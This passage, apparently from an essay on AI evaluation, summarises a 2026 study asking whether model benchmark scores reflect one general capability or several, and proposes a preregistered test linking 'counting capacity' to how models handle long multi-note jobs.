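*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows how to run such a comparison fairly. It covers 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tool use. Zhu predicted the scores on each of those four from the other 11 benchmarks, without using the benchmark's own scores at any step of the calculation.

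Several underlying factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one general factor, reducing mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on scores scaled to a variance of 1. Yet the four work-related benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu therefore recommends testing prediction as well as the structure of the scores, because the two tests can lead to different conclusions.

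The advantage also depended on the prediction method, holding for linear methods but reversing for those based on decision trees. Even the work-related benchmarks are tests, so forecasting how models behave in use would require records of what they did for actual users.

Researchers could test Dai and Fan's idea about notes by giving the same long job to models with similar general ability but different counting capacities, and steadily increasing the number of notes each model had to combine. They would publish in advance the number at which they expected each model to fail. If the models with low counting capacity failed earlier, as forecast, and the result held for models from companies outside the original analysis, counting capacity would have predicted something new about how models perform in use. If general ability predicted the failures just as well, the correlation between counting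 capacity and METR's time horizon would probably have another cause, such as differences in how companies train their models.
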